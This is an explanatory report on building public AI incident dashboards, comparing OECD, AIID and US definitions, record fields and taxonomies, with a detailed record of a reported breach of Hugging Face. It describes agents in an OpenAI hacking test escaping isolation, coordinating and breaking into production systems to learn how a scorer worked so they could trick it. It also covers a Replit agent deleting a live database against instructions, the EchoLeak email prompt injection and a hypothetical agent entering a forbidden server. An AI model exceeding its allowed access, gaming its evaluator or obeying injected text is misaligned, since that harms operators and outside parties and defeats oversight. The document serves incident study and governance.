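# Public dashboards of AI incidents and national AI capacity for intergovernmental meetings

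## What an AI incident dashboard is

An AI incident dashboard is a public web page that summarises recorded harms from artificial intelligence in figures, charts and maps, and updates as new records arrive. Pages of roughly this kind already exist. A more ambitious version would also show each country's AI capacity, such as computing power, trained people and regulators who understand the technology, so that governments could consult both kinds of data when they meet to discuss AI.

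The main meeting of that sort is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is held annually and is open to all 193 UN member states and to companies, researchers and civil society. According to the UN, it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will next meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its scientific counterpart is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts with a UN mandate to publish a yearly report assessing the evidence.

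A delegate preparing for the New York meeting may want to know how many people AI systems have harmed in her country since the Geneva meeting, and whether accidents with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) are becoming more common in her region. She may also want to know whether her regulator could investigate a serious incident at home and, if not, who would help.

She can do part of this today. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which automatically finds events in the news. She can filter those events by country, industry, type of harm, group affected and the autonomy of the AI system, and see how the numbers have changed over time. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that people edit by hand, also has search, tables and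 a map.

She can't learn from either how many people AI has harmed. The OECD labels AIM a beta version of a "media discourse monitor", which is fair because its charts track events that journalists wrote about. The country menu has lacked Kazakhstan, Tanzania, Zambia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, whose UN ambassador will co-chair the New York session. She would have to look beyond the incident pages to answer her questions about regulators and outside help.

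### From a report to a dashboard

A dashboard's totals depend on what its makers choose to count. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, distinguish reports from incident records. A report is a source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice. An incident record is the editors' short account of one event, including what happened, what part the AI system played and who was harmed. Many reports can support one record. If a local paper describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the editors add the regulator's notice to the existing record, and the incident count stays the same.

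By September 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page showed a typical example of a report and the incident it supports. Report 7977 covers the guilty plea of a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California. It supports Incident 1697, in which the officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. Judging by the numbering, counting reports instead of incidents would give a total more than four times as large for the same material. Even 1697 is probably slightly higher than the number of incidents in the database, because editors merge duplicates and retire the spare numbers.

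The database is the organised collection of incident records, which users can search and count, and the dashboard is a page that summarises it. The dashboard adds no facts of its own, so its charts reflect every decision about where one event stops and the next begins. Some of those decisions have no agreed answer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists among its unsolved questions whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model counts as one incident or many.

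### What counts as an incident

The OECD's definition depends on actual harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, call an event an **AI incident** when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- injury or other harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
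- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

That list is wide enough to include a ruined reputation and copyright infringement during training, before anyone has used the system. Deliberate misuse counts as well as malfunction. An **AI hazard** is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to any of the same harms. Hazards include **near misses**, which are events that could have become incidents but did not. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, experts and officials deliberated over these terms for more than 18 months and left each country free to decide which incidents and hazards to address.

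The AIID's editors, by contrast, accept an event as an incident if a source alleges harm or near harm to people, property or the environment and an AI system played an important part in it. To judge the system's part, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They record public claims without ruling on each one. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury or loss. Atherton and McGregor usually leave out cases where a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. The AIID classes risks that have not yet produced an event separately, as "issues".

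A third definition, from October 2026, comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which it calls "super intelligence" agents. A **control incident** occurs when an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed, and the action breaks explicit or implicit limits that the operator set on the task or on human oversight. The event counts whether or not it causes harm or affects anyone outside the organisation. If an attacker tricks the agent with a malicious prompt, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed, so it is not a control incident.

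The agencies also define a control near miss as an occurrence that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Such an event came close to breaching the operator's limits but may not have come close to injuring anyone. The US agencies therefore use "near miss" differently from the OECD, and the AIID's "near harm" is narrower than the OECD's term. A dashboard with a "near misses" column would have to state which definition it uses.

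Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 do not define "incident" in general but set their own, narrower triggers for reporting.

### Three events under three definitions

Three invented cases show how much the choice matters.

A warehouse robot arm, running on ordinary vision software, swings towards a worker. A colleague cuts the power and nobody gets hurt.

A software company tells an AI agent to repair one program. The agent finds a password and uses it to log in to another of the company's servers, although its instructions prohibited this. It changes nothing there and logs out. Engineers find traces of the login the next morning.

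A criminal uses AI to clone a woman's voice and phones her father, who transfers his savings.

| Invented event | OECD definition | AIID definition | US federal definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague stops the robot arm | Hazard (near miss) | Incident (near harm) | Not covered |
| Agent enters a forbidden server | Hazard | Issue at most | Control incident |
| Father pays the voice-cloning criminal | Incident | Incident | Not covered |
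| **Incidents counted** | **1** | **2** | **1** |

The OECD and US columns each total one, but for different events. Small changes in the facts would change the totals. If a bank clerk had stopped the father's transfer, the OECD count would fall to zero while the AIID count stayed at two. If an AI agent had been controlling the robot arm and strayed from its task, the US agencies could have counted that too, because unauthorised use of physical machinery is one of their examples. Some labels also depend on judgement. Two careful people might disagree about whether the agent's visit to the server "could plausibly" have led to harm.

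Each definition suits the people who wrote it. Delegates need the OECD's incidents to see whom AI has hurt, and control incidents to see whether companies can keep their agents within bounds. An OECD-style page would mix control incidents with every other kind of hazard. A dashboard for governments could show these categories side by side, but it would be a mistake to add them into one headline number.

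### "Live" data and capacity data

"Live" dashboards update on different schedules. The OECD's *AI Incidents* describes AIM as tracking incidents "in real-time", but the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the process runs once a day on events one to four days old, so that the press has time to cover them. The AI Incident Database (AIID) site changes whenever its editors add or merge a record, and the AIID also publishes written roundups that each cover three months. These schedules do not determine how old the events are, so a record added today may describe something that happened last year. Delegates to a yearly meeting would gain more from a dated copy that everyone in the room has open than from updates by the minute. Atherton and McGregor advise anyone auditing the AIID from a downloaded copy to note its date and check important findings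 against the live site.

Capacity data cover a country's computing power, internet connections, data, skills and institutions for building, using and governing AI, along with the help it gives or receives to develop them. Computing power is easy to chart. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the United States at 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China at 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries. Institutional capacity is harder to chart. The Panel also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models, which a count of chips would not show. A country can have millions of chatbot users but nobody in government able to investigate an incident. Most capacity figures also change more slowly than a daily feed of incidents,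 so a page showing both would need to date them separately.

### Has anyone joined the two?

The OECD comes closest to a single dashboard of AI incidents and national capacity. The menu on its AI website, visible above *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, links to AIM (its AI incidents monitor), a "live data" section, an index of countries' progress in carrying out the OECD's recommendation on AI, and a toolkit that helps governments map their own policies. These are separate tools on one site, so a delegate who wanted to compare her country's incidents with its capacity would have to open several of them and do it herself.

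In its written submission to the first Global Dialogue, the OECD (2026) offered the UN much of this material as "a shared empirical foundation for policy dialogue". The offer included AIM, live dashboards on AI investment, research and policy, and a catalogue of more than 2,200 policy initiatives from over 88 jurisdictions and organisations. The OECD also linked weak AI governance in many poorer countries to shortages of connectivity, data, skills, computing power, policy tools and money. It did not propose putting incidents and capacity on one page. The delegate could answer only some of their questions with the listed dashboards, because investment and research output are poor indicators of whether a regulator can examine a failed system.

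No formal proposal for a combined dashboard has been found, but one could easily be among the 1,532 written submissions the United Nations received before Geneva. Other contributors asked for things a dashboard would need. The IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* called for mandatory disclosure of incidents, which would give any dashboard more to draw on than news coverage. Costa Rica's speaker proposed at one Geneva session, according to a United Nations transcript, that countries advance shared terminology, comparable risk classifications and interoperable incident reporting before the 2027 Dialogue. The Dialogue is not a negotiating forum, so the delegates in Geneva had no text in which to adopt the idea.

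## What an incident record should contain

Two countries can compare their AI incidents only if they record the same information about each one. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), the OECD's proposal, lists 29 criteria selected from 88 candidates. The candidates came from AIM, the AIID, an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems and an OECD portal for product recalls. Ten criteria were chosen because at least three of those four sources already used them. The other 19 cover things the ten missed, such as details of the AI model or of the person filing the report.

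Only seven of the OECD's 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the event, who is reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. Reporters may leave out the date, the country, the system's name and the company behind it. A short form probably brings in more reports, and a victim may not know the other details. But a report could meet the OECD's requirements and still be useless to a delegate who wants last year's incidents in her own country. Perset and colleagues let anyone who builds a reporting form make more criteria mandatory. A dashboard for governments should require at least the date and the country.

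In 2025 the OECD planned to open AIM to public submissions that use its list as their format. Sidhu and colleagues compare this format with two others. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has proposed components for mandatory reports, and the European Commission has published draft templates for the serious incidents that companies must report under the EU AI Act.

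*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourth scheme, which already catalogues 487 public disclosures about AI agents, made between 2022 and early September 2026. Kumar and colleagues declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

| Field | OECD | CSET | European Commission | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
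| Dates | First known occurrence (optional) | A timeline | Start, end and detection | Date of disclosure |
| System | Name and version (optional), task, autonomy | Technical documents about the model and its data | Registration and serial numbers, software version | Kind of agent, vendor, autonomy |
| Affected | Many groups, including children and workers | Affected people and organisations | Users | Whether any real party suffered |
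| Harm | Type and severity (mandatory) | Type and severity, plus whether it can be remedied | Type and severity | Consequences, real or only demonstrated |
| Cause | Set categories | Set categories | Two open questions, with root cause to follow | Who or what acted, and what triggered it |

### Time, system and place

A full record gives the dates when the event started, when it ended and when someone noticed it. The start date determines which year's total the event belongs in. The gap between start and detection shows how long the problem went unnoticed. The Commission asks for all three dates but, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, does not formally define them.

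Suppose a benefits office installs software in March that wrongly rejects claims. Staff repair it in June, and the last claimant gets her money in November. June and November are both reasonable end dates for the incident. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that would give June, because it defines the end as the day the system returned to normal. Reporters would also mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. This seems well worth an extra tick-box, because a dashboard could then leave guesses out of its monthly charts.

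The system's name and version let a reader see whether one product keeps failing and whether an update fixed the problem. The Commission's registration and serial numbers would work well for a medical scanner but less well for a chatbot, because the provider can change the model without changing the name on the screen. Outsiders often can't fill in this field at all, since a woman whose loan application fails, for example, may not know that software scored it.

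A reader also needs to know who developed the system and who deployed it, meaning who put it to use. The developer may be able to fix a fault in the design, while the deployer chose to rely on the system in that setting. The OECD has a single criterion for both. If a hospital uses a diagnostic tool that a start-up built on a larger company's model, the entry could name all three without showing what each did.

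The location of an incident determines which regulator should act and which country's figures include it. It is hard to record when the victim, the company and the servers are in different countries. The OECD lets reporters select several countries, which is sensible, but the same incident then appears in several national counts, so adding them does not give a world total. Kumar and colleagues record no country. They also searched mainly in English, so they cannot say how well the registry covers any region, and the delegate could not use it to learn about her own region.

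### Harm, cause and response

The field for people affected should record how many people an incident hurt and whether it hurt some groups more than others. The Commission's template concentrates on users, a term that excludes, for example, a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi. The OECD's list of groups is wider, and Sidhu and colleagues would count users and non-users separately. These numbers are often unavailable at first, so Sidhu and colleagues suggest leaving them to a follow-up report. A company that discovers a leak, for example, may need weeks to work out whose data it lost.

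An incident record should state the type of harm, so that a health ministry, for example, can find the cases that concern it. It should also state the severity, so that a dashboard doesn't give a death the same weight as a rude reply from a chatbot. The OECD's scale has five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. Reporters can add figures for deaths, injuries or financial losses, but they don't have to, so many records may have a severity label without any figures to support it.

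Kumar and colleagues separate harm that happened from harm that someone showed was possible. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Their registry lists the deletion as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data. Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to a customer from this flaw, known as EchoLeak, so they list it as demonstrated. Readers who want to know what attackers could do need both records, but a count of damage should include only the Replit one.

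Anyone running a similar system will want to know the cause, to judge whether the same thing could happen to them. The cause is also the field reporters are least able to fill in early. The Commission first asks only for what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause to a final report. The OECD and CSET offer detailed categories from the start. The OECD's include overreliance, intentional misuse and human error.

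Categories are easier to count, but a reporter who has to choose one on the second day will often guess, and that guess will end up in a chart. The Commission's approach seems safer, as long as the final report arrives. Sidhu and colleagues propose giving each incident an identification number that links the first report, the follow-ups and the final report.

An incident record should include evidence so that readers can check its other contents. Kumar and colleagues admitted a record to their catalogue only if they could open at least one supporting source and quote a passage that established the event. They excluded 52 leads that failed this test. They acknowledge that a quotation proves only that the source made a claim, and 30 of their 487 records rely on second-hand reports.

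The last part of a record should describe the response, so that readers know whether the system is still running and what others might copy. The OECD lists prevention, mitigation, ceasing and remediation as possible actions, all optional. Outside reporters rarely know what a company did after an incident, and the company's own claim that a fix works is weak evidence unless someone else has tested it.

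### What agent incidents add

An ordinary record might state that an agent emailed a customer list to a stranger. To learn why, an investigator would need to know what the agent had read, what instructions it had and how it got access to the list. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes collecting three kinds of information for this purpose.

- Activity logs hold everything that went into and came out of the agent, including its instructions, the web pages it read, its written reasoning and its actions.
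- System details cover the exact version, its settings, how the developer trained it and what changed in recent updates.
- Tool information covers what the agent could use, such as a browser or a payment account, with what permissions, and any errors that occurred.

Ezell and colleagues link this information to three groups of causes. System factors are problems in how the developer built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the code around the model. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an ambiguous task or a web page with malicious text hidden in it. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handles the task, in which it overlooks or misreads something, chooses badly or carries out a good plan badly. They use this last term to classify behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

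In the case of the customer list, the logs could show that the agent had just read a malicious page. The system details could show whether a filter should have caught the text. The tool information would show how the agent could reach the list. Each finding suggests a different repair, and more than one may be needed.

Most of this can't go on a public page because logs contain people's private messages and system details can contain trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues would therefore limit the incident report to the exact version, a description of the tools and a redacted log. The company would keep the full logs, training details and change history, and show them to investigators on request.

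An incident record can include an AI system's logs only if the company still has them. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. If someone discovers an incident six weeks later, the log may be gone. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that reporting rules specify which data the developers of the most advanced models must preserve. Even a complete log may not show why an agent acted as it did, because its written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions.

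EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, shows how much information a public incident record can lack. Ezell and colleagues could establish that the attack began with a malicious email and that Copilot's filters failed to stop it, but not how the filters worked, or whether Copilot missed the hidden commands or recognised them and complied anyway. Without the logs, they also could not judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate.

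The same gaps appear throughout the Agent Incident Registry. Kumar and colleagues included a field for the agent's access to tools, but it is marked "unknown" in all 487 records. In 390 records, the sources don't show how the safeguards performed. Marking these gaps as unknown is better than leaving them blank, because a reader could take a blank to mean that the agent had no safeguards, when in fact nobody outside the company could find out whether it did.

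### Sorting records by cause and by harm

A dashboard can't chart 1,000 free-text descriptions until someone sorts them into a fixed set of categories, called a taxonomy. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the main taxonomies for AI incidents classify either why an incident happened or what harm it did.

In the first family, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault led to the incident. An editor can mark each label as "known" or "potential", which is useful when the only source is a news story. The simpler causal taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) records whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the event happened before or after deployment.

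CSET's framework separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. MIT's domain taxonomy sorts incidents into seven broad areas and 24 narrower ones.

A database can label the same incident by its cause and by its harm, and neither label is more correct. For example, if a hiring tool rejects older applicants because its training data contained few of them, an engineer will look for the incident under data faults, while a labour ministry will look for it under discrimination.

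The AIID hosts the GMF, CSET and MIT taxonomies side by side, partly because its founders expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues think using several taxonomies does less damage than using competing definitions of "incident". Readers can use a chart of causes alongside a chart of harms, but governments eventually have to reconcile their definitions because whether a company has a legal duty can depend on them.

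Perset and colleagues count 70 criteria in the version of CSET's taxonomy that the AIID uses and 18 in GMF, so coding an incident fully takes a lot of work. No taxonomy has been applied to every incident in the AIID. A pie chart of CSET harms therefore describes only the incidents that someone has coded, and a dashboard should show the number of coded incidents beside the chart.

Taxonomies also become outdated. One that sorted incidents by technology and was written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Adding categories solves that problem but means the counts can no longer be compared with those from earlier years. Broad categories can also hide the detail that matters most for prevention. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one linked to unexpected braking and the other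 to a misread stop sign. A coarse taxonomy could give both the same labels for harm and technical cause, even though engineers would need to fix different things. Classifiers disagree too, which affects how much readers can trust the totals.

### One record: the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its infrastructure (Cyber Daily, *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

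OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. The agents got online anyway, then used exposed login details and software flaws to enter parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had neither told them to enter those systems nor intended it.

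Two longer accounts followed on 26 August: a technical report from OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The record below draws on these accounts and the earlier disclosures.

| Field | Public by 21 July | Added or corrected later | Still empty after the August reports |
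|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | None for the attack itself | Start, end and detection, though sources differ | One agreed start date |
| System | GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unnamed model | The unnamed model was an internal research prototype | Its name and version |
| Developer and deployer | Unknown on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | OpenAI in both roles | None |
| Place | Systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face | Servers in four cloud regions | The countries |
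| Affected | Hugging Face | Account holders on other services | Number of people; name of one service |
| Harm | Access to some internal data and credentials | Agents ran code on 41 server processes and copied four private code repositories | Independent view of the full extent |
| Scale | No count of agents | About 1,200 agents communicating, about 700 of them attacking | None |
| Cause | Agents wanted the test's solutions | Agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | Independent account of how training led to this |
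| Evidence | Company statements | METR's analysis of about 1,300 transcripts | The full transcripts |
| Response | Tighter controls and a joint investigation | OpenAI stopped the test, withdrew the model and published a plan | Independent check of the fixes |

Dates are among the hardest fields to fill in, although they look like the simplest. By 29 July, Fortune (2026) had reported, based on Hugging Face's account, that the attack ran from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI later dated the start of the relevant events to 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. It also described earlier events that it treats as precursors. Agents had begun leaving one another messages on an internal software service in May, and agents took over that service on 26 June.

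The detection date is also unclear. OpenAI's response began with an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to an alert on 27 June, which responders had traced to agents using the improvised message board. On-call staff decided not to stop the test.

OpenAI took 11 days to detect the problem if the record runs from 8 July to 19 July, but only one day if it runs from 26 June to 27 June. If a coder pairs the 8 July start with the 27 June alert, the record will show that OpenAI detected the incident before it began. This record should probably start on 8 July, give 19 July as the detection date and link to separate records for May and June. The description should mention the June alert, because OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster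 response.

The system field was accurate but at first misleading. OpenAI named only GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so a reader might reasonably have blamed a product that customers were already using. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts that model's share at roughly 5% of the activity. Most of the rest came from the research prototype, which still has no public name. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in the test also ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

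The first records also had the scale wrong or missing. Hugging Face had counted some 17,600 actions by late July, most of which failed, but that count didn't show how many agents were involved. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts METR's figure with the earlier belief that there were only one or two. The difference matters to anyone studying control of AI systems, because METR found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up work between them.

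The entry for cause changed too. In July OpenAI described agents so intent on solving the test that they broke in to get its solutions. METR concluded that most of the agents were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many of their tasks could not be solved in the intended way. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

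METR's explanation rests on much better evidence than the July statement because the investigators could read the agents' written reasoning. But they spent only six days at OpenAI's offices and had to hand much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information and limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning. METR states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. This field could fairly be marked "estimated".

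The investigation covered what the agents did and why they appeared to do it. Greenblatt notes that it did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the planned fixes. OpenAI's own explanation is partly that it trained the prototype to be highly persistent, but no outsider has tested this explanation in these reports. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in July that METR wanted independent researchers to investigate or at least review the most serious cases, including how an agent's motives arose from its training.

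Some entries had to be corrected after publication. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach traces how Hugging Face revised the length of the attack and its description of the datasets. On 30 July, Hugging Face also clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test. A database that copied the first version and never updated it would have kept those errors. It also could not have named the developer during the five days before OpenAI came forward. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing agents to whoever is responsible for them.

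Once the facts are recorded, a coder can add the labels. The US federal agencies' definition of a control incident fits well, because the agents took significant uninstructed action that broke their operator's limits. Under the OECD's criteria, the AI systems were a direct cause and the harm was at least economic or to property. "Incident" seems the right severity on the public facts, though a coder who gives more weight to the stolen credentials might choose "serious incident". In the Agent Incident Registry's terms, the agents acted, the harm was real and no outside attacker triggered their actions.

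The intent field in MIT's causal taxonomy is harder to fill in. OpenAI did not intend the attack, but many agents took part after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task. "Intentional" is therefore defensible if whoever codes the incident treats the AI as the cause. Timing is also hard to code because the prototype was never released, while GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale.

The same autonomy label can cover very different incidents. Kumar and colleagues class the Replit agent as semi-autonomous because it acted without approval for each step but within a task that a user had given it. By the same reasoning, 700 agents that organised their own attack on another company would also be semi-autonomous, since each had started from a task set by OpenAI. Legal classifications of the breach also differ. According to GovAI, California officials said it fell below the state's threshold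 for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

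## How public databases find and count incidents

The OECD's AIM uses software that scans the news every day to look for events like the Hugging Face breach. The AIID relies on people who send in articles, court filings and other documents. The AIAAIC Repository records incidents involving algorithms and automation as well as AI, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker adds new labels to the AIID's records. All four use public material, so they miss whatever companies tell governments only in confidence.

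### AIM: from news articles to entries

AIM gets its articles from Event Registry, a news-monitoring service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's methodology page. An earlier OECD post instead listed 150,000 news sources and more than a million stories a day. The methodology page is probably more reliable, but the discrepancy makes it hard to tell how much of the world's press AIM covers.

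Event Registry groups articles about the same happening into clusters it calls events. The OECD's software then selects the events that belong in AIM. This table shows the models the OECD still listed in December 2026, although all were old by then.

| Step | What does the work | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Event Registry groups articles on one happening | It splits one event or merges two |
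| Retrieval | AIM takes events with AI-related tags, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car" | Articles blame "the council's software" and never mention AI |
| Selection | GPT-4o mini discards events that seem unrelated, then GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events | The smaller model discards a real incident, so the larger one never receives it |
| Article check | The same two models classify each article, and the most common label wins | Several outlets repeat one mistaken account |
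| Description | o3-mini writes the title, summary and labels from three articles by different outlets | Early articles are wrong or incomplete |
| Grouping | Software finds the ten most similar entries, and o3-mini judges whether any belongs with the new one | One event becomes two entries, or two events become one |

The selection step removes almost all of the roughly 1,000 AI-related events that AIM's software analyses each day. The OECD's page gives the number kept as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. The live site's total supports the higher figure. It rose from about 18,935 incidents and hazards when the newest entry was dated 10 November 2026 to about 19,660 when the newest was dated 5 December, or about 29 a day. Some of that growth could come from older events, which the OECD is still re-annotating.

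Most of the discarded events are presumably product launches and business news. Readers can't check this, because AIM displays only the events it kept, and the methodology page gives no estimate of how many real incidents the software discards.

The article check is a vote, so it can give the wrong result when early reports outnumber a later, better-informed one. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a cyclist. Two national outlets report that day that she escaped unhurt, and a local paper reports the next morning that she has a fractured skull. If the models class the first two articles as describing a hazard and the third as describing an incident, AIM will record a hazard.

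None of these steps checks whether a story is true. One 2026 entry concerns a claim that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, had replaced most of a software development workforce. The OECD's AI-generated explanation describes the information as unverified and anonymous but still classifies the event as an incident because jobs had supposedly been lost. That is a reasonable reading of the OECD's definition if the story is accurate. The OECD warns users that it does not independently verify the articles' contents, and its published method includes no human review of entries.

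AIM's daily run adds new articles to an entry only for four days after the event. According to the OECD, the software is likely to treat anything published later as a separate event. AIM writes the summary and labels when it first adds the entry, so a correction published two weeks later may appear in a different entry, if at all.

AIM adopted this process in November 2024 and used traditional machine learning before that. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes one of the older tools, which scored how positive or negative an article was from the words in its first five sentences. The OECD is reprocessing the old entries with the new method but had not finished by December 2026. Until it finishes, a chart that spans November 2024 may mix two ways of choosing incidents.

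The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to AIM, and in 2025 it was already planning to accept public submissions. Both changes would make AIM less dependent on journalists, but neither was running in early December 2026.

### The AIID: from submissions to incident numbers

Each AIID record starts with someone submitting something they have read. Most contributors come across an article and pass it on, but a few set up keyword alerts, or use Google Translate and language models to find stories in other languages. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from anonymous ones. The AIID's coverage therefore depends heavily on what a hundred or so people happen to read.

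An editor then decides whether the submission meets the AIID's definition of an incident. Atherton and McGregor also require a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and adequate evidence.

A chatbot outage that annoys thousands of people fails this test unless it has serious consequences, such as interrupting emergency care. A made-up court case in a lawyer's private draft usually fails too, but it passes once the lawyer files the document with a court.

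If the event qualifies, the editor searches the database for it under different names, spellings and places. If the event is already there, the editor adds the new document to the existing record. Otherwise the editor creates a record with a new incident number, writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and names the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. Editors may use AI tools, but they must open the source themselves and check every important field against it. Classifying the incident under a taxonomy is optional.

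Repeated failures are harder to count. Suppose a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, and a month later another car running the same software blocks a second ambulance for a similar reason. The AIID calls the later event a **variant**, a distinct event involving the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm. If the later car came from a different company, the event would get its own incident number and perhaps a link to the earlier one. Editors can also give a variant its own number if grouping it with the original would hide something important, such as a different city's response. A fault that recurs 50 times could therefore add anywhere from one to 50 incidents to the total.

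Coordinated campaigns raise a similar problem. If a gang runs hundreds of deepfake advertisements, the editors can treat the campaign as one incident. They can also open a separate record for a victim whose case has its own date, place and consequences, and both records can cite the same article. Atherton and McGregor warn against creating a record for every post or target. Their advice is sensible for people looking for cases, but it means that an incident number can represent one person or thousands.

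Human editing takes time. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that, two years after the launch, submissions that did not meet the criteria had built up in the review queue. The AIID has grown faster since. It added 148 incident numbers from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), compared with 101 from August to October 2025. At its recent pace, AIM adds 148 entries in about five days.

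The delay between an event and its AIID record varies enormously. On 21 September 2026 the AI Incident Database home page included these recent additions:

- An Australian patient's medical record falsely stated that she used psychedelic mushrooms, because of an error by an AI note-taker. The AIID listed the case on 18 September, five weeks after the news story.
- A police lieutenant in Kansas used licence-plate readers to monitor his estranged wife. A local station covered his arrest in October 2022, and the AIID listed it almost four years later.
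- A student stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich in October 2024. The AIID added the attack in September 2026, using a German-language article about an indictment which alleged that he had planned it with ChatGPT.

The Kansas case was missing until someone eventually added it. Faster editing might not have helped in the Zürich case, because ChatGPT's alleged role may not have been public until the indictment. Editors date an incident by when the harm happened if they can establish this, and use the publication date only as a last resort. A late record therefore changes the total for a past year. If the delegate copied the AIID's 2024 figure in January 2025, that figure is now out of date.

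### AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository concentrates on harm and misuse, with particular attention to transparency and accountability, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026). Each entry has a written summary, links to sources, and fields for the developer, the deployer, the system's purpose, the ethical issues and what happened afterwards. Because the repository covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, it is useful to delegates who care about automated government decisions. A benefits system that follows simple fixed rules might qualify for AIAAIC but not count as AI elsewhere.

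Popchanovska and colleagues used 1,478 entries from AIAAIC, 1,200 from the AIID and 7,027 from AIM. AIAAIC is probably larger than their sample, since they mention that its taxonomy draws on more than 2,000 real incidents. The same incident can appear in all three collections, and they did not remove these duplicates before their analysis, so their total of 9,705 entries is not a count of distinct incidents.

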